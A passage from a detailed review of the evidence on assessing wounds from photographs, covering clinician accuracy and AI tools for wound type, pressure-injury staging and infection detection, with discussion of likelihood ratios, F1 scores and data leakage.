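| 10 | Venous ulcer judged arterial | Months of slower healing | Mostly | Clinical reasoning |
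| 11 | Uninfected wound judged infected | Drug side effects, resistance, a wasted visit | Mostly; resistance can persist | Guidelines with low-quality evidence |
| 12 | Dermatitis judged to be a pressure injury | Continued skin damage, possible infection | Usually | Studies of dermatitis, not of mislabelling |

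## Studies of clinicians judging wounds from photographs

Several research teams have compared bedside examinations of wounds with assessments by clinicians who saw only photographs. These studies show how often experts miss an infection when they have much the same information as the software. They are also relevant to the software because most of these tools are trained on clinicians' labels.

### Infection in phone photographs

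*The validity and reliability of remote diabetic foot ulcer assessment* (van Netten, Clark and colleagues, 2017) covered 50 people with diabetic foot ulcers, recruited from four clinics in Brisbane. A podiatrist who trained others in ulcer care examined each ulcer in person and answered 12 questions about it, nine on clinical features such as infection, ischaemia and slough, and three on treatment. A research assistant then took four pictures with an iPhone 4: a close-up, a wider shot with at least 4 to 6 cm of surrounding skin, the whole foot, and the opposite side of the foot. The assistants had an hour's training and little or no clinical experience, much like the patients, relatives and home nurses who usually take such pictures.

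Five podiatrists from other clinics answered the same questions from the pictures. One was a new graduate who had never treated diabetic feet, and the most senior had treated them for 13 years. They could zoom in and had a summary of the patient's illnesses, foot history, nerve damage and arterial disease, but they did not know the ulcer's size, depth or age. At least two weeks later, they judged the same pictures again.

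The examining podiatrist found infection in nine of the 50 ulcers (18%). Neither the average sensitivity nor specificity of the remote readers for infection exceeded 80%, the threshold van Netten and colleagues had set for a high score. The sensitivity estimate is imprecise because, with only nine infections, each miss lowered a reader's sensitivity by 11 percentage points. Experience made little difference, as the most senior podiatrist did about as well as the new graduate across all the questions.

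### Likelihood ratios

Van Netten and colleagues relied mainly on likelihood ratios, which express how far a reading should change a clinician's mind:

- Positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity / (1 − specificity). This is how many times more often readers say "infected" of an infected ulcer than of an uninfected one.
- Negative likelihood ratio = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. This is the same comparison for the answer "uninfected".

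A likelihood ratio of 1 means the reading carries no information. Van Netten and colleagues followed the convention that a positive ratio above 5 or a negative ratio below 0.2 counts as strong evidence.

Multiplying the odds of infection before a reading by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. In Brisbane there were 9 infected ulcers and 41 uninfected ones, so the odds before a reading were 0.22. The positive ratio for infection was somewhere between 1.3 and 4.2, the range for all the questions. An answer of "infected" therefore raised the chance of infection from 18% to between 22% and 48%. The negative ratio for infection was between 0.33 and 0.88, so an answer of "uninfected" lowered the chance to between 7% and 16%. Even with the most favourable ratios, about half of the "infected" answers and one in 15 of the "uninfected" answers would be wrong.

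Unlike predictive values, likelihood ratios do not depend directly on prevalence, so a clinician can apply them in another clinic if the patients are similar. If half of the ulcers are infected, the odds of infection before the reading are 1. With a negative likelihood ratio of 0.33 or more, an ulcer that these readers judged uninfected would still have at least a 25% chance of being infected, which is far too high to justify sending the patient home.

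### Agreement on infection and urgency

Two randomly chosen Brisbane readers gave the same answer about infection for 58% of the ulcers, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.16, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people who each called a random 30% of the ulcers infected would also agree 58% of the time. Readers agreed with their own earlier answers for 73% of the ulcers (kappa 0.47).

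Readers did even worse on ischaemia, where their agreement was 54%, although the clinical summary stated whether the patient had arterial disease.

The treatment question closest to triage was how soon the patient should come in. Van Netten and colleagues counted "same day" and "next day" as urgent. The examining podiatrist rated 22 of the 50 patients (44%) urgent, while the share among the remote readers ranged from 0% to 66%. By that podiatrist's ratings, a reader who rates nobody urgent under-triages all 22, and one who rates 33 patients urgent over-triages at least 11. Some of the spread may come from differences in caution rather than in what the readers saw, because two podiatrists can rank the ulcers in the same order and still use different thresholds for urgency. Either way, a patient's wait would have depended heavily on who assessed the photographs.

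Other studies found much better agreement, though under easier conditions. A review of remote care for people with limb loss, *COVID‐19*, describes an experiment by Rintala and colleagues in which a clinician rated a photograph of a wound and then the wound itself, with 92% agreement. The same person gave both ratings, so the result is little evidence of whether a second clinician would agree. *Harnessing Digital Health Technologies to Remotely Manage Diabetic Foot Syndrome* cites a simulation by Mammas and colleagues in which ten specialists classified a foot ulcer remotely with an average accuracy of 89%. Because the simulation used only one ulcer, it is weak evidence for relying on remote classification in routine care.

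### Adding skin temperature

A thermometer can measure skin warmth, which a photograph does not show. In *Assessment of Signs of Foot Infection in Diabetes Patients*, Hazenberg, van Netten and colleagues (2014) tested the two together on 38 patients in the Netherlands, mostly men in their fifties to seventies. The patients placed their feet on a glass plate above a camera, which photographed the soles under three kinds of lighting. A researcher then measured the temperature at six points on each sole and called a point a hotspot if it was more than 2.2 °C warmer than the same point on the other foot.

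Two wound specialists examined the feet in person and judged the photographs two and four weeks later. The figures for each specialist are below.

| Method | Target | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Redness | 57% and 50% | 86% and 87% |
| Hotspots | Infection | 90% and 94% | 21% and 10% |
| Hotspots, redness and visible ulcers combined | Infection | 70% and 61% | 79% and 80% |

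The first row concerns redness, not infection. In photographs, the specialists missed about half of the redness that they had seen when they examined the same foot in person. Temperature alone identified nearly every infection but also flagged most uninfected patients. This is unsurprising because 30 of the 36 patients had a hotspot, and ulcers and Charcot feet can be warm without being infected. Higher cut-offs, up to 5.2 °C, did not help.

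Hazenberg and colleagues found the combined rule by trial and error on the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Its likelihood ratios are about 3 for a flag and 0.4 to 0.5 for an all-clear, which falls short of strong evidence by the convention used in the Brisbane study. It missed 6 of 20 infections by one specialist's count and 7 of 18 by the other's. Hazenberg and colleagues consider these misses acceptable because the photographs showed an ulcer, so the patients would have been referred anyway. That reasoning holds for screening feet at home, but not for a tool used to decide which known ulcers can wait.

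Other thermal studies disagree with one another. *Assessing diabetic foot infections with the ThermoScale* (2020) reports a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 61.5% at nearly the same cut-off, 2.15 °C. *Telehealth and telemedicine applications for the diabetic foot*, a 2019 review by Hazenberg, aan de Stegge and colleagues, cites a cohort of 362 patients with infected foot ulcers in which the temperature difference between the feet did not change significantly. Temperature may well add information to a photograph, but nobody has established how much.

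### Surgical wounds

*Diagnostic accuracy of telemedicine for detection of surgical site infection* (Lathan, Sidapra and colleagues, 2022) pooled 17 studies that compared remote and face-to-face assessments. None of the studies used AI.

| Remote method | Studies | Observations | Infections | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
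| Photograph | 5 | 1,638 | 61 | 63.9% (30.4–87.8) | 92.6% (89.9–94.5) |
| Telephone | 9 | 7,143 | 360 | 97.0% (70.8–99.8) | 97.7% (92.0–99.4) |
| Questionnaire | 3 | 2,656 | 221 | 69.8% (32.6–91.7) | 97.6% (88.7–99.5) |

A caller who never sees the wound can do better than a surgeon looking at a photograph of it, because the caller can ask about pain, fever and discharge, and follow up on vague answers. The patient can also report what happened over several days, whereas the photograph shows one moment.

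Differences between the studies may still explain much of the gap. No study tried both methods on the same patients, and Lathan and colleagues found a risk of bias in every one. Several of the telephone studies were of women who had had caesarean sections, while the photograph studies covered general, vascular and trauma surgery. The interval for photographs is so wide that the true sensitivity could be anywhere from poor to good. Lathan and colleagues counted only superficial infections, because deep ones are hard to diagnose remotely, so the figures exclude the infections that do the most harm.

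The high specificity offers limited reassurance because only 3.7% of the wounds were infected. Lathan and colleagues report that when a wound was judged uninfected from a photograph, the judgment was right 97.6% of the time, but calling every wound uninfected without looking would have been right 96.3% of the time. They report a positive predictive value of 15.6%, while the pooled sensitivity and specificity imply about 25% at that prevalence. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but by either estimate most wounds judged infected were not.

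Photographs seem to work better as an addition to the patient's own account. *Remote assessment of surgical site infection (SSI) using patient-taken wound images* (Macefield, Blazeby and colleagues, 2023) cites a UK randomised trial in which adding images to reported symptoms raised specificity from 84.4% to 93.6%.

### Easier questions

Clinicians do much better from photographs when they only have to decide whether a wound is present. In *The validity and reliability of diagnosing foot ulcers*, which used the same kind of glass-plate camera, four foot specialists detected ulcers with 88% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and their agreement with the live examination reached a kappa of 0.87.

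A recent home study points the same way. Abbott, Franklyn and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Possibility of Recurrent Diabetic Foot Ulcer Prevention*, gave 27 people with healed foot ulcers a scanner that looks like a bathroom scale. It photographs the soles and takes their temperature while the patient stands on it for 30 seconds. To check the pictures, a podiatrist examined 264 areas of skin in the clinic and sorted each into one of four groups: ulcer, other area of concern, callus, or no problem. Two remote observers sorted the same areas from scans taken within four days of the visit. Their kappas against the podiatrist were 0.67 and 0.63. (The kappas in these studies rest on slightly different formulas, so small differences between them mean little.)

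Each observer identified four of the five areas that the podiatrist had found to need attention, a sensitivity of 80%. Because there were only five such areas, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 28% to over 99%. The observers' specificities were 100% and 99.2%. Bluedrop Medical, which makes the scanner, funded the study.

The scanner flagged all seven ulcers that appeared during the study, or the damage that preceded them. In five of these cases, the sign observers noticed was a new bandage, which is useful for a monitoring service but shows that somebody had already spotted a problem. None of the seven feet showed a temperature change.

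Abbott and colleagues recruited only people without an active infection or ulcer. Their results therefore support using photographs to find new skin damage, but do not show whether anyone could tell from the same photographs that the damage was infected. The 2019 telehealth review's favourable conclusion about photography is also based largely on simpler tasks, such as finding ulcers and measuring their area.

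### Whether a newer camera would help

The Brisbane results came from photographs taken with an iPhone 4, a now obsolete phone that went on sale in 2010 and had a camera of about five megapixels. Van Netten and colleagues accept that newer phones might improve accuracy but doubt the gain would be large.

Part of their reasoning is that better equipment had not solved the problem elsewhere. The specialists overlooked half of the redness even though the Dutch glass-plate camera had controlled lighting and a fixed distance. In *Remote assessment of diabetic foot ulcers using a novel wound imaging system*, Bowling, King and colleagues used a three-dimensional camera and reported good overall agreement with in-person examination, but the images could not show whether a wound was moist, and agreement was lowest on matters of judgement. The Brisbane readers also mostly thought their pictures were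 good enough, but this is weak evidence because a reader can't easily tell what a picture doesn't show.

Patients who photograph their wounds usually take adequate pictures. In a study by Macefield and colleagues, 52 of 89 surgical patients took a total of 102 photographs, and at least two of three surgeons judged 87 of these sufficient for assessing infection. The study did not test whether the surgeons could diagnose infection correctly from the photographs.

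An ordinary camera of any quality cannot record warmth or pain, and this is the stronger reply to the objection. In the Dutch results, which give a rough idea of how much this matters, the combined rule missed about a third of the infections. Most of the missed infections were in ulcers with a hotspot but no redness that the specialists could see in the photograph. A sharper image might have shown faint redness in some of these ulcers, but in others the specialists had probably relied on touch or smell.

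The Brisbane figures may well be somewhat higher with a 2026 phone, especially for redness and slough, so a new study on current phones would be worthwhile. Some of the variation would remain because, as Lysnychka and colleagues point out, there is no universal protocol for photographing wounds. The *Diabetic foot ulcer photography study* is designed to show how much image size and magnification matter, but its four clinicians judge standardised pictures of 300 patients for healing, not infection.

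### Disagreement as a limit on labels

A model trained on readers' labels learns to predict what a reader would say, but when readers contradict themselves, some of the variation is random and no model can predict it. The Brisbane readers repeated their own answer about infection for 73% of the ulcers. If a reader gives his or her usual answer with probability q and each reading is independent, the chance of the same answer twice is q² + (1 − q)², which equals 73% when q is about 84%. A model that always gave the reader's usual answer would therefore match at most about 84% of that reader's labels, and fewer if some ulcers are harder to judge than others.

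Poor labels also distort a model's measured accuracy. In another invented example, 180 of 1,000 ulcers are infected, and one reader labels them all with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. The reader labels 290 ulcers infected, of which 126 really are. A model that flagged exactly the 180 infected ulcers would match only 126 of those 290 labels, so the study would report a sensitivity of 43%. A model that copied the reader's labels would score 100% but miss 54 infections.

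Taking a majority vote among several readers cancels some of the random slips. It does nothing about errors that the readers share.

Reading official definitions of infection helps some clinicians agree but not others. In *Agreement among Healthcare Professionals in Ten European Countries in Diagnosing Case-Vignettes*, 100 infection-control physicians and 86 surgeons judged written cases of suspected surgical site infection. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the physicians scored 0.41 and the surgeons 0.24. After they read the official definitions, the physicians' score rose to 0.57 and the surgeons' fell to 0.09. Smaller groups can agree more closely. *Technological Advances in Clinical Definition and Surveillance Methodology for Surgical Site Infection* cites a test in which four surgeons judged photographs of incisions, with agreement (kappa) between 0.43 and 0.76.

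Labels from bedside examinations are better because the examiner can assess all the signs, but they can also be wrong. The two Dutch specialists had 13 and 17 years of training in foot care and had examined a patient together beforehand to align their standards, but their kappa for infection in live examinations was only 0.44. Van Netten and colleagues cite two studies with much higher agreement at the bedside, so the Dutch figure may be low. A study that relies on a single examiner, as the Brisbane study did, cannot measure agreement between examiners.

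### Outcomes as labels

Software could judge wounds more accurately than the clinicians who label its training photographs. A model trained on labels from many clinicians can average out their individual errors and so outperform a typical one. It could improve further if its labels came from patient outcomes, such as whether the wound later needed surgery, because those labels don't depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. If photographs contain faint signs of trouble that clinicians overlook or weigh badly, a model could learn to use them.

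Van Netten and colleagues mention a precedent, a neural network that matched specialists at recognising three types of skin cancer after training on 129,450 images. In 2017 no comparable collection of reliably labelled foot ulcer images existed. Soft-tissue infection also lacks a test as decisive as a biopsy is for skin cancer.

Labelling wound photographs with patients' outcomes can't add information that the photographs lack. *Predictors of Lower-Extremity Amputation in Patients With an Infected Diabetic Foot Ulcer* followed 575 patients at 14 European clinics, of whom 159 (28%) had an amputation. The independent predictors of amputation included discharge and swelling around the wound, which a photograph can partly capture. They also included a foul smell, fever, a raised C-reactive protein and a probe that touched bone, which a photograph can't show.

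Outcomes also depend on much besides infection. In the Brisbane study, 62% of patients had already had an amputation, so a model trained to predict amputation might do well simply by recognising feet with missing toes. Also, if doctors spot an infection early and cure it with antibiotics, the model learns from the good outcome that similar-looking wounds are safe to leave untreated.

Labeling each wound by what clinicians find in the days just after the photograph would avoid some of this. They could examine the patient at once and again two or three days later, add test results, and record any infection whether or not treatment cured it. They would have to do this for every wound, including those that looked fine in the picture, because otherwise infections that aren't visible in photographs would be labeled as healthy wounds in the training data.

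## Image tests of wound type and pressure injury stage

Most tests of wound software use photographs and don't directly involve patients. A team trains a network on most of a set of labelled photographs, then counts how often its answers match the labels on the rest. Recent systems that name a wound's type or stage often score around 90% on such tests. A system with an average that high can still frequently confuse two particular classes, and its accuracy can fall sharply on photographs from another hospital.

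### Pressure injury or dermatitis

Brehmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish pressure injuries from incontinence-associated dermatitis, using photographs from university hospitals in Munich and Essen. Three wound experts labelled each of 1,555 photographs, and the team kept the 1,514 on which at least two agreed. Of these, 763 showed a pressure injury and 339 showed dermatitis. The two-way test left out the rest, which the experts had marked as unusable or as showing both conditions. Nurses see patients with both conditions, so the test was easier than classifying wounds on a ward.

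Besides the photograph, the network received the wound's location and scores for the patient's mobility, perception and continence. Continence alone is a strong clue, since a continent patient can hardly have incontinence-associated dermatitis. The team trained the network on 80% of the photographs and tested it on the other 20%.

Brehmer and colleagues report their results mainly as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which machine-learning papers call recall and precision:

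F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The hypothetical infection tool from the first section, with 90 true positives, 180 false positives and 10 false negatives, has an F1 of 180 / 370, or 49%. A tool that caught a third of infections, and whose flags were correct 90% of the time, would also score 49%, so F1 doesn't show whether a tool mostly raises false alarms or mostly misses infections. When there are several classes, researchers often calculate F1 for each class and take the plain average (macro F1), so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

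| Reader | Injury or dermatitis: accuracy, F1 | Pressure injury category: accuracy, F1 | Dermatitis category: accuracy, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 94%, 93% | 83%, 75% | 57%, 53% |
| Wound expert 1 | 90%, 88% | 70%, 53% | 43%, 34% |
| Wound expert 2 | 89%, 88% | 72%, 52% | 39%, 29% |
| Health worker without wound expertise | 82%, 77% | 47%, 33% | 16%, 15% |

The network beat both experts on all three tasks. The percentages for the two-way task fit a test set of 221 photographs, 153 of them pressure injuries, on which the network made 13 errors. In seven or nine of these errors, depending on which published figure is used to calculate the number, the network classified a pressure injury as dermatitis. This mistake is more dangerous than the reverse, and it affected about one pressure injury in 20.

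Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a tool assigns pressure injury categories, because 503 of the 742 photographs with an agreed category were in category 3. A tool that assigned every photograph to category 3 would be right 68% of the time, almost as often as the experts, but its macro F1 would be only 20%. Categories 1 and 4 had only 25 and 27 photographs. That leaves about five of each for testing, so a single photograph can change the sensitivity for either category by 20 percentage points.

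A confusion matrix shows which classes a tool mixes up. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and every other cell counts one kind of error. Among pressure injuries, the network most often confused category 2 (partial-thickness skin loss) with category 3 (full-thickness skin loss).

The dermatitis matrix is more worrying because the network had trouble telling infected from uninfected dermatitis in patients with broken skin. The experts classified dermatitis with the Ghent tool, which has four categories: 1A, 1B, 2A and 2B. A 1 means the skin is intact, a 2 means it is broken, and a B means there are clinical signs of infection. Brehmer and colleagues report that the network tended to confuse 2A with 2B. The 93% score doesn't include these errors, because both categories count as "dermatitis" in the two-way task.

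### Types of leg and foot ulcer

In *Machine learning model to classify chronic leg wounds and identify pyoderma gangrenosum*, Busch, Richter and colleagues (2025) classified a harder set of wound types. They used 3,674 photographs from three specialised wound centres, 85% for training and 15% for validation. If they also used the validation photographs to choose between versions of the network, the results below are somewhat better than it would achieve on new photographs.

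| True type | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Diabetic foot ulcer | 97% |
| Pyoderma gangrenosum | 94% |
| Venous ulcer | 92% |
| Mixed venous and arterial ulcer | 78% |
| Arterial ulcer | 74% |

Overall accuracy was 90%, but the network mislabelled about a quarter of arterial ulcers. The sensitivities don't show which label it gave them instead. This matters because "mixed" would at least prompt a nurse to check the blood supply, while "venous" could lead to compression of a leg that can't tolerate it.

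The 94% for pyoderma gangrenosum is impressive because doctors often misdiagnose the disease. But the disease is rare, so most flags could still be wrong in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 1% of ulcers there are pyoderma gangrenosum and the network wrongly gives this label to 3% of the others. Among 1,000 ulcers, it would flag about nine of the ten true cases and 30 other ulcers, so about three in four flags would be false.

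Some systems don't distinguish venous from arterial ulcers. In *Automated multi-class wound assessment using dedicated instance segmentation models for boundary detection*, Tusar, Fayyazbakhsh and colleagues (2026) sorted 2,963 photographs into burns, pressure injuries, diabetic foot ulcers, surgical wounds and "vascular ulcers", a class that covers both. Their best F1 for wound type was 88%. A nurse can't tell from the label "vascular ulcer" whether compression is safe, so this score isn't comparable with the one from Busch and colleagues.

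Neuwieser, Jami and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Venous and Arterial Ulcer Images Through the Grad-CAM Lens*, tested only whether networks could tell venous from arterial ulcers. They checked the diagnoses for their 607 photographs against tests of the blood vessels, which makes the labels more trustworthy than diagnoses made from the photographs alone. The networks' accuracy ranged from 72% to 98%. However, the photographs came from only 72 patients, so part of that spread may be due to chance, and the test score of the best of several networks usually overstates its accuracy.

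The choice and cropping of photographs also affect scores. Birkner, Schalk and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-Assisted Differential Diagnosis of Pyoderma Gangrenosum and Venous Ulcers*, trained a network on 422 pictures selected by experts, who are likely to prefer clear examples. In *Automatic Wound Type Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks*, a network trained on 863 cropped pictures distinguished diabetic foot ulcers from venous ulcers with an F1 of 85% on cropped test pictures but only 70% on full ones. Phone photographs are uncropped, so a tool needs a reliable cropping step or training on full pictures.

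### Six pressure injury categories

Many staging systems cover only Stages 1 to 4. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) also included unstageable and deep tissue injuries in *Construction and validation of a multi-function artificial intelligence–assisted system for pressure injury*. Ward nurses at two hospitals in Changshu, China, took 1,815 photographs during routine care. Two specialists labelled them independently, and a senior specialist made the final decision.

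The reported overall accuracy of 92.6% is the average of six yes-or-no accuracies, one for each category ("Stage 3 or not?", and so on), not the share of wounds that the network staged correctly. If the network classifies a Stage 2 wound as Stage 3, the error lowers the accuracy for those two categories but not for the other four. Readers can calculate the counts from the published percentages.

| True category | Wounds | Correct | Sensitivity | Published yes-or-no accuracy |
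|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 20 | 17 | 85% | 95.6% |
| Stage 2 | 29 | 22 | 76% | 89.3% |
| Stage 3 | 44 | 34 | 77% | 85.0% |
| Stage 4 | 21 | 16 | 76% | 93.1% |
| Deep tissue injury | 12 | 11 | 92% | 96.5% |
| Unstageable | 11 | 8 | 73% | 96.4% |
| All | 137 | 108 | 79% | 92.6% (average) |

The network categorized 79% of the 137 wounds correctly. Its accuracy for unstageable injuries was 96.4%, although it missed three of the 11. A network that never labelled a wound "unstageable" would still have an accuracy of 92% on this measure, because 126 of the 137 wounds were not unstageable. The network's answers add up to only 132, so five of its 29 errors seem to be wounds to which it gave no category.

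An accuracy of 79% may be close to what specialists manage from photographs. In *Integrating Wound Images and Clinical Text for Pressure Injury Assessment* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), three wound-care nurses staged 20 photographs and got 75% to 80% right. All three agreed on only 65% of the photographs. Twenty photographs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result fits the earlier evidence that expert labels are uncertain.

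### Photographs from another hospital

Wang, Wang and colleagues also validated their networks externally, on 391 cases from a hospital in Yunnan, China, that had supplied no training data. The training photographs came from public collections, with 1,952 cases in all. The best photograph-only network staged 85% of the public test cases correctly. On the hospital's cases, the photograph-only networks staged between 18% and 30% correctly, compared with 17% for random guessing among six categories.

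Several differences probably contributed to the fall. The hospital used different cameras and annotators, and most of its cases were Stage 1 or Stage 2, whereas the public collections contained mainly Stage 4, Stage 2 and unstageable injuries. The study shows that a good score on public photographs doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere, though one study can't show that every staging network would fail this badly.

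The team's final system, which also reads a written description of the wound, did much better. Wang, Wang and colleagues give its accuracy on the hospital's cases as 82.9% in one place and 92.3% in another. Neither figure measures how well software reads a photograph alone, because whoever writes the description has already done much of the staging. The descriptions contain phrases such as "full-thickness skin loss", which nearly defines Stage 3, and a network that read only the text staged 99.5% of the public test cases correctly.

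The team compared 15 combinations of image network and language model and chose the final one by its results on the hospital's cases, so those cases were no longer an independent test of it. Some simpler combinations reached 98.4% on the same cases, even though their image and text parts did little better than guessing when tested separately. It is hard to see how two nearly uninformative inputs could together produce such a high score, and another team would need to repeat the result before anyone relied on it.

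The published confusion matrices for the final system show that the version with 92.3% accuracy made 30 staging errors. It labelled 11 deep tissue injuries as unstageable and another 10 as Stage 4, which together account for 21 of the errors. Its sensitivity for deep tissue injury was 66.7%, which is consistent with 42 correct out of 63. If so, it staged about 97% of the other wounds correctly. Labelling a deep tissue injury as unstageable or Stage 4 overstates the open damage, so it is less dangerous than labelling it as Stage 1.

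The system also assessed whether each wound needed debridement, the removal of dead tissue. It was correct in 321 of 391 cases (82%). In 37 cases it answered "no" when the annotators thought the wound needed debridement, and a nurse who followed this advice would leave dead tissue in the wound. In the other 33 errors, it answered "yes" when the annotators thought the wound didn't need debridement.

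### Data leakage

A test on held-out photographs is fair only if there is no data leakage, meaning that no information about the test set reached the network during training. In wound collections, leakage usually occurs because photographs of the same patient are in both sets. Clinics photograph the same wound every week or two. If one picture is in the training set and the next is in the test set, the network can match the foot, an old scar or the bedsheet and repeat the earlier label without having learned anything about wounds in general.

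Leakage is almost certain when a team splits photographs at random. If each photograph has an 80% chance of going into training, and a patient has n photographs, the chance that a given test photograph has at least one companion in the training set is

1 − 0.2^(n − 1)

This probability is 80% for a patient with two photographs and over 99% for a patient with four. Neuwieser and colleagues' collection averages eight photographs per patient, so a random split would put nearly every test patient in the training set too. Assigning all of a patient's photographs to the same set prevents this overlap, but only some teams did so.

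| Study | Photographs | Source of labels | Separation of training and test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brehmer and colleagues | 1,102 in the two-way task | Agreement of at least two wound experts | 80:20; no grouping by patient described |
| Tusar and colleagues | 2,963 from public sources | One annotator, with two wound experts checking | Five rounds, each testing on a different fifth; near-identical pictures removed first |
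| Wang, Xu and colleagues | 1,815 from two hospitals | Two specialists and a senior adjudicator | 1,336 for training, 334 for validation, 145 for testing; each patient in one set only |
| Wang, Wang and colleagues | 1,952 public cases and 391 from a hospital | Panels of nurses and clinicians | Separate hospital for the external test |

Public collections also often contain altered copies of the same picture. Han and colleagues, whose staging application the first section described, used 1,138 public images of healthy skin, but only 347 were original photographs and the rest were flipped, rotated or blurred copies. Software can find most such copies, as Tusar and colleagues did before splitting their data, but it won't detect that two different photographs show the same patient. Public photographs usually have no patient identifiers, so nobody can fully rule out leakage in a test that relies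 on them.

Leakage is easy to miss even in a team's own data. Han and colleagues tested their application on 112 photographs of pressure injuries that they believed had not been used to develop its verification gate. In a later audit, file names were compared after removing the prefixes and suffixes that software had added, and 18 of the photographs turned out to share a source with the gate's development material, which left 94. All 94 had still been used to train the detector, the part of the application that finds possible wounds, so the share of wounds it found in them is probably too high. The team had no patient identifiers, so it couldn't check for repeated patients.

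### Forced choices and the verification gate

A collection made up entirely of pressure injuries can't show what a staging network does with anything else. The network's last step turns a raw score z for each stage into a share p:

p(stage k) = exp(z for stage k) / sum of exp(z) over all four stages

The four shares add up to 1 whatever the photograph shows, so at least one is 0.25 or more. The stage network therefore still assigns a stage if the detector marks healthy skin as a wound.

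Without the gate, the application that Han and colleagues studied assigned a stage to 269 of the 1,138 images of healthy skin (23.6%). These images produced 345 false detections, of which the network classified 151 as Stage 3 and eight as Stage 4. The winning share averaged 0.80 across the false detections and exceeded 0.90 in 44% of them, so accepting only high-confidence results would still have left many false detections.

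Making the detector stricter is a poor fix because it then misses more pressure injuries. Raising its threshold from 0.20 to 0.40 reduced the number of healthy images assigned a stage to 141, but it also reduced the number of pressure injuries found from 280 to 254 out of 311.

The verification gate checks each detection before staging and does not change the detector. To find examples of the detector's mistakes, Han and colleagues ran it on public photographs of ears, hands and feet, and of red or round objects such as tomatoes, strawberries and lipsticks. They trained the gate to reject cut-outs of whatever the detector mistook for a wound, along with some random background, and to accept cut-outs of pressure injuries. They compared this with training the detector itself further on photographs without wounds.

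| Version | Healthy-skin images given a stage (of 1,138) | Pressure injuries still detected (of 110) |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 269 (23.6%) | 107 |
| Gate with threshold 0.70, as in the application | 54 (4.7%) | 106 |
| Gate with threshold 0.95 | 42 (3.7%) | 104 |
| No gate, detector retrained with wound-free photographs | 62 (5.4%) | 106 |

At the application's threshold, the gate removed four-fifths of the false stagings but missed one more pressure injury. If a nurse photographed 900 areas of healthy skin and 100 pressure injuries, the gate would, at these rates, reduce false stagings from about 212 to 43 and raise missed injuries from about three to four. Retraining the detector worked nearly as well, although the retrained version missed three injuries that the original had detected and found two that the original had missed. The benefit seems to come from training a network on images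 without wounds, which can be done with or without a separate gate.

The true proportion of missed wounds is probably higher, because the 110 injuries are in the 94 photographs that had already helped to train the detector. Injuries in new photographs would be harder to find. In the original set of 112 photographs, the gate rejected two real injuries that the detector had found, one at Stage 1 and one at Stage 3. It scored both below 0.08, so sending borderline cases to a clinician would not have caught either. The application also doesn't show when it has rejected something, so a nurse who sees no stage may conclude that the skin is healthy.

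The gate's success with healthy skin may also be partly due to differences in camera or lighting, because the photographs of pressure injuries came from a hospital and those of healthy skin came from a public collection. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate these effects from differences in the skin itself. A few of the remaining false detections were patches that looked abnormal, so some of the "healthy" labels may be wrong.

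Other kinds of wound remain the larger problem. Even with the gate, the application gave a pressure injury stage to 178 of 328 public images of diabetic foot ulcers (54%). When the detector had correctly located an ulcer, the gate accepted it as a pressure injury 83% of the time. The gate's AUC was 0.98 for distinguishing pressure injuries from healthy skin, but 0.81 for distinguishing them from diabetic foot ulcers. Its training data had included almost no other kinds of wound, so it learned to recognise wounds in general.

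Han and colleagues propose that a clinician should confirm pressure as the cause before anyone reads the stage. They also suggest training the tool on dermatitis, skin tears, burns and other lookalikes, and having it pass doubtful photographs to a clinician instead of classifying them (deferral). They would keep the box visible for rejected detections so that a nurse could inspect the skin or take another picture. They have not yet built or tested any of these safeguards.

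## Image tests of infection detection

Models usually score lower at detecting infection than at identifying wound type. The infection labels are also less certain, because the labelers often had only the photograph.

### The foot ulcer collections of 2020 and 2021

Much of this work relies on photographs from Lancashire Teaching Hospitals in England, which Goyal and colleagues released in 2020. Busaranuvong, Agu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Explainable, Multi-modal Wound Infection Classification from Images Augmented with Generated Captions* that two consultants in diabetic foot disease labelled the photographs by eye, without medical notes or test results. An "infected" label therefore means that the wound looked infected to a specialist in a photograph, without the bedside examination used in the Brisbane study.

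Goyal and colleagues' collection contains 2,946 infected and 2,946 uninfected image crops. Some show the same wound at different magnifications, so there are fewer wounds than crops. Their system classified infection with 73% accuracy and ischaemia with 90% accuracy. Ischaemia may be easier to see because it often leaves dead tissue, while an early infection may show only as redness.

In a public challenge that followed in 2021, teams had to sort ulcers into four classes: infection, ischaemia, both or neither. Lysnychka and colleagues report a best F1 of about 0.63. They also list later systems that detected only infection, with accuracies of 78%, 80% and, on the challenge photographs, 98%. Data leakage would explain the jump to 98% if crops of the same wound were in both the training and test sets. A yes-or-no classification is easier than a four-way one, but that difference hardly explains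 so large a jump.

Busaranuvong, Agu and colleagues did not divide any patient's pictures between the training and test sets. Their system, SCARWID, writes a one-sentence caption for the photograph and combines the picture and caption into a list of numbers. It then finds the five most similar cases among 1,024 labelled examples and gives the label that most of them have. Its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 78%, compared with 83% and 74% without the captions.

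The captions are not fully independent of the consultants' infection labels. The team trained the captioning model on descriptions by GPT-4o, a multimodal model from OpenAI, and gave GPT-4o the label for each wound before it wrote the description. A caption that ends "indicative of infection" is therefore partly a guess at the label.

Small differences in accuracy on this collection are weak evidence that one system is better than another. The team's previous system, ConDiff, had a published accuracy of 83% but reached 78% when the team retrained it and tested it on the same split as SCARWID.

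### How Infection-Reasoner learned

In April 2026, Busaranuvong and colleagues introduced Infection-Reasoner, the model from the first section that writes out its reasons. They built it for pressure injuries and venous and arterial ulcers as well as diabetic foot ulcers. They trained it in two stages, starting from Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a general model with 4 billion parameters.

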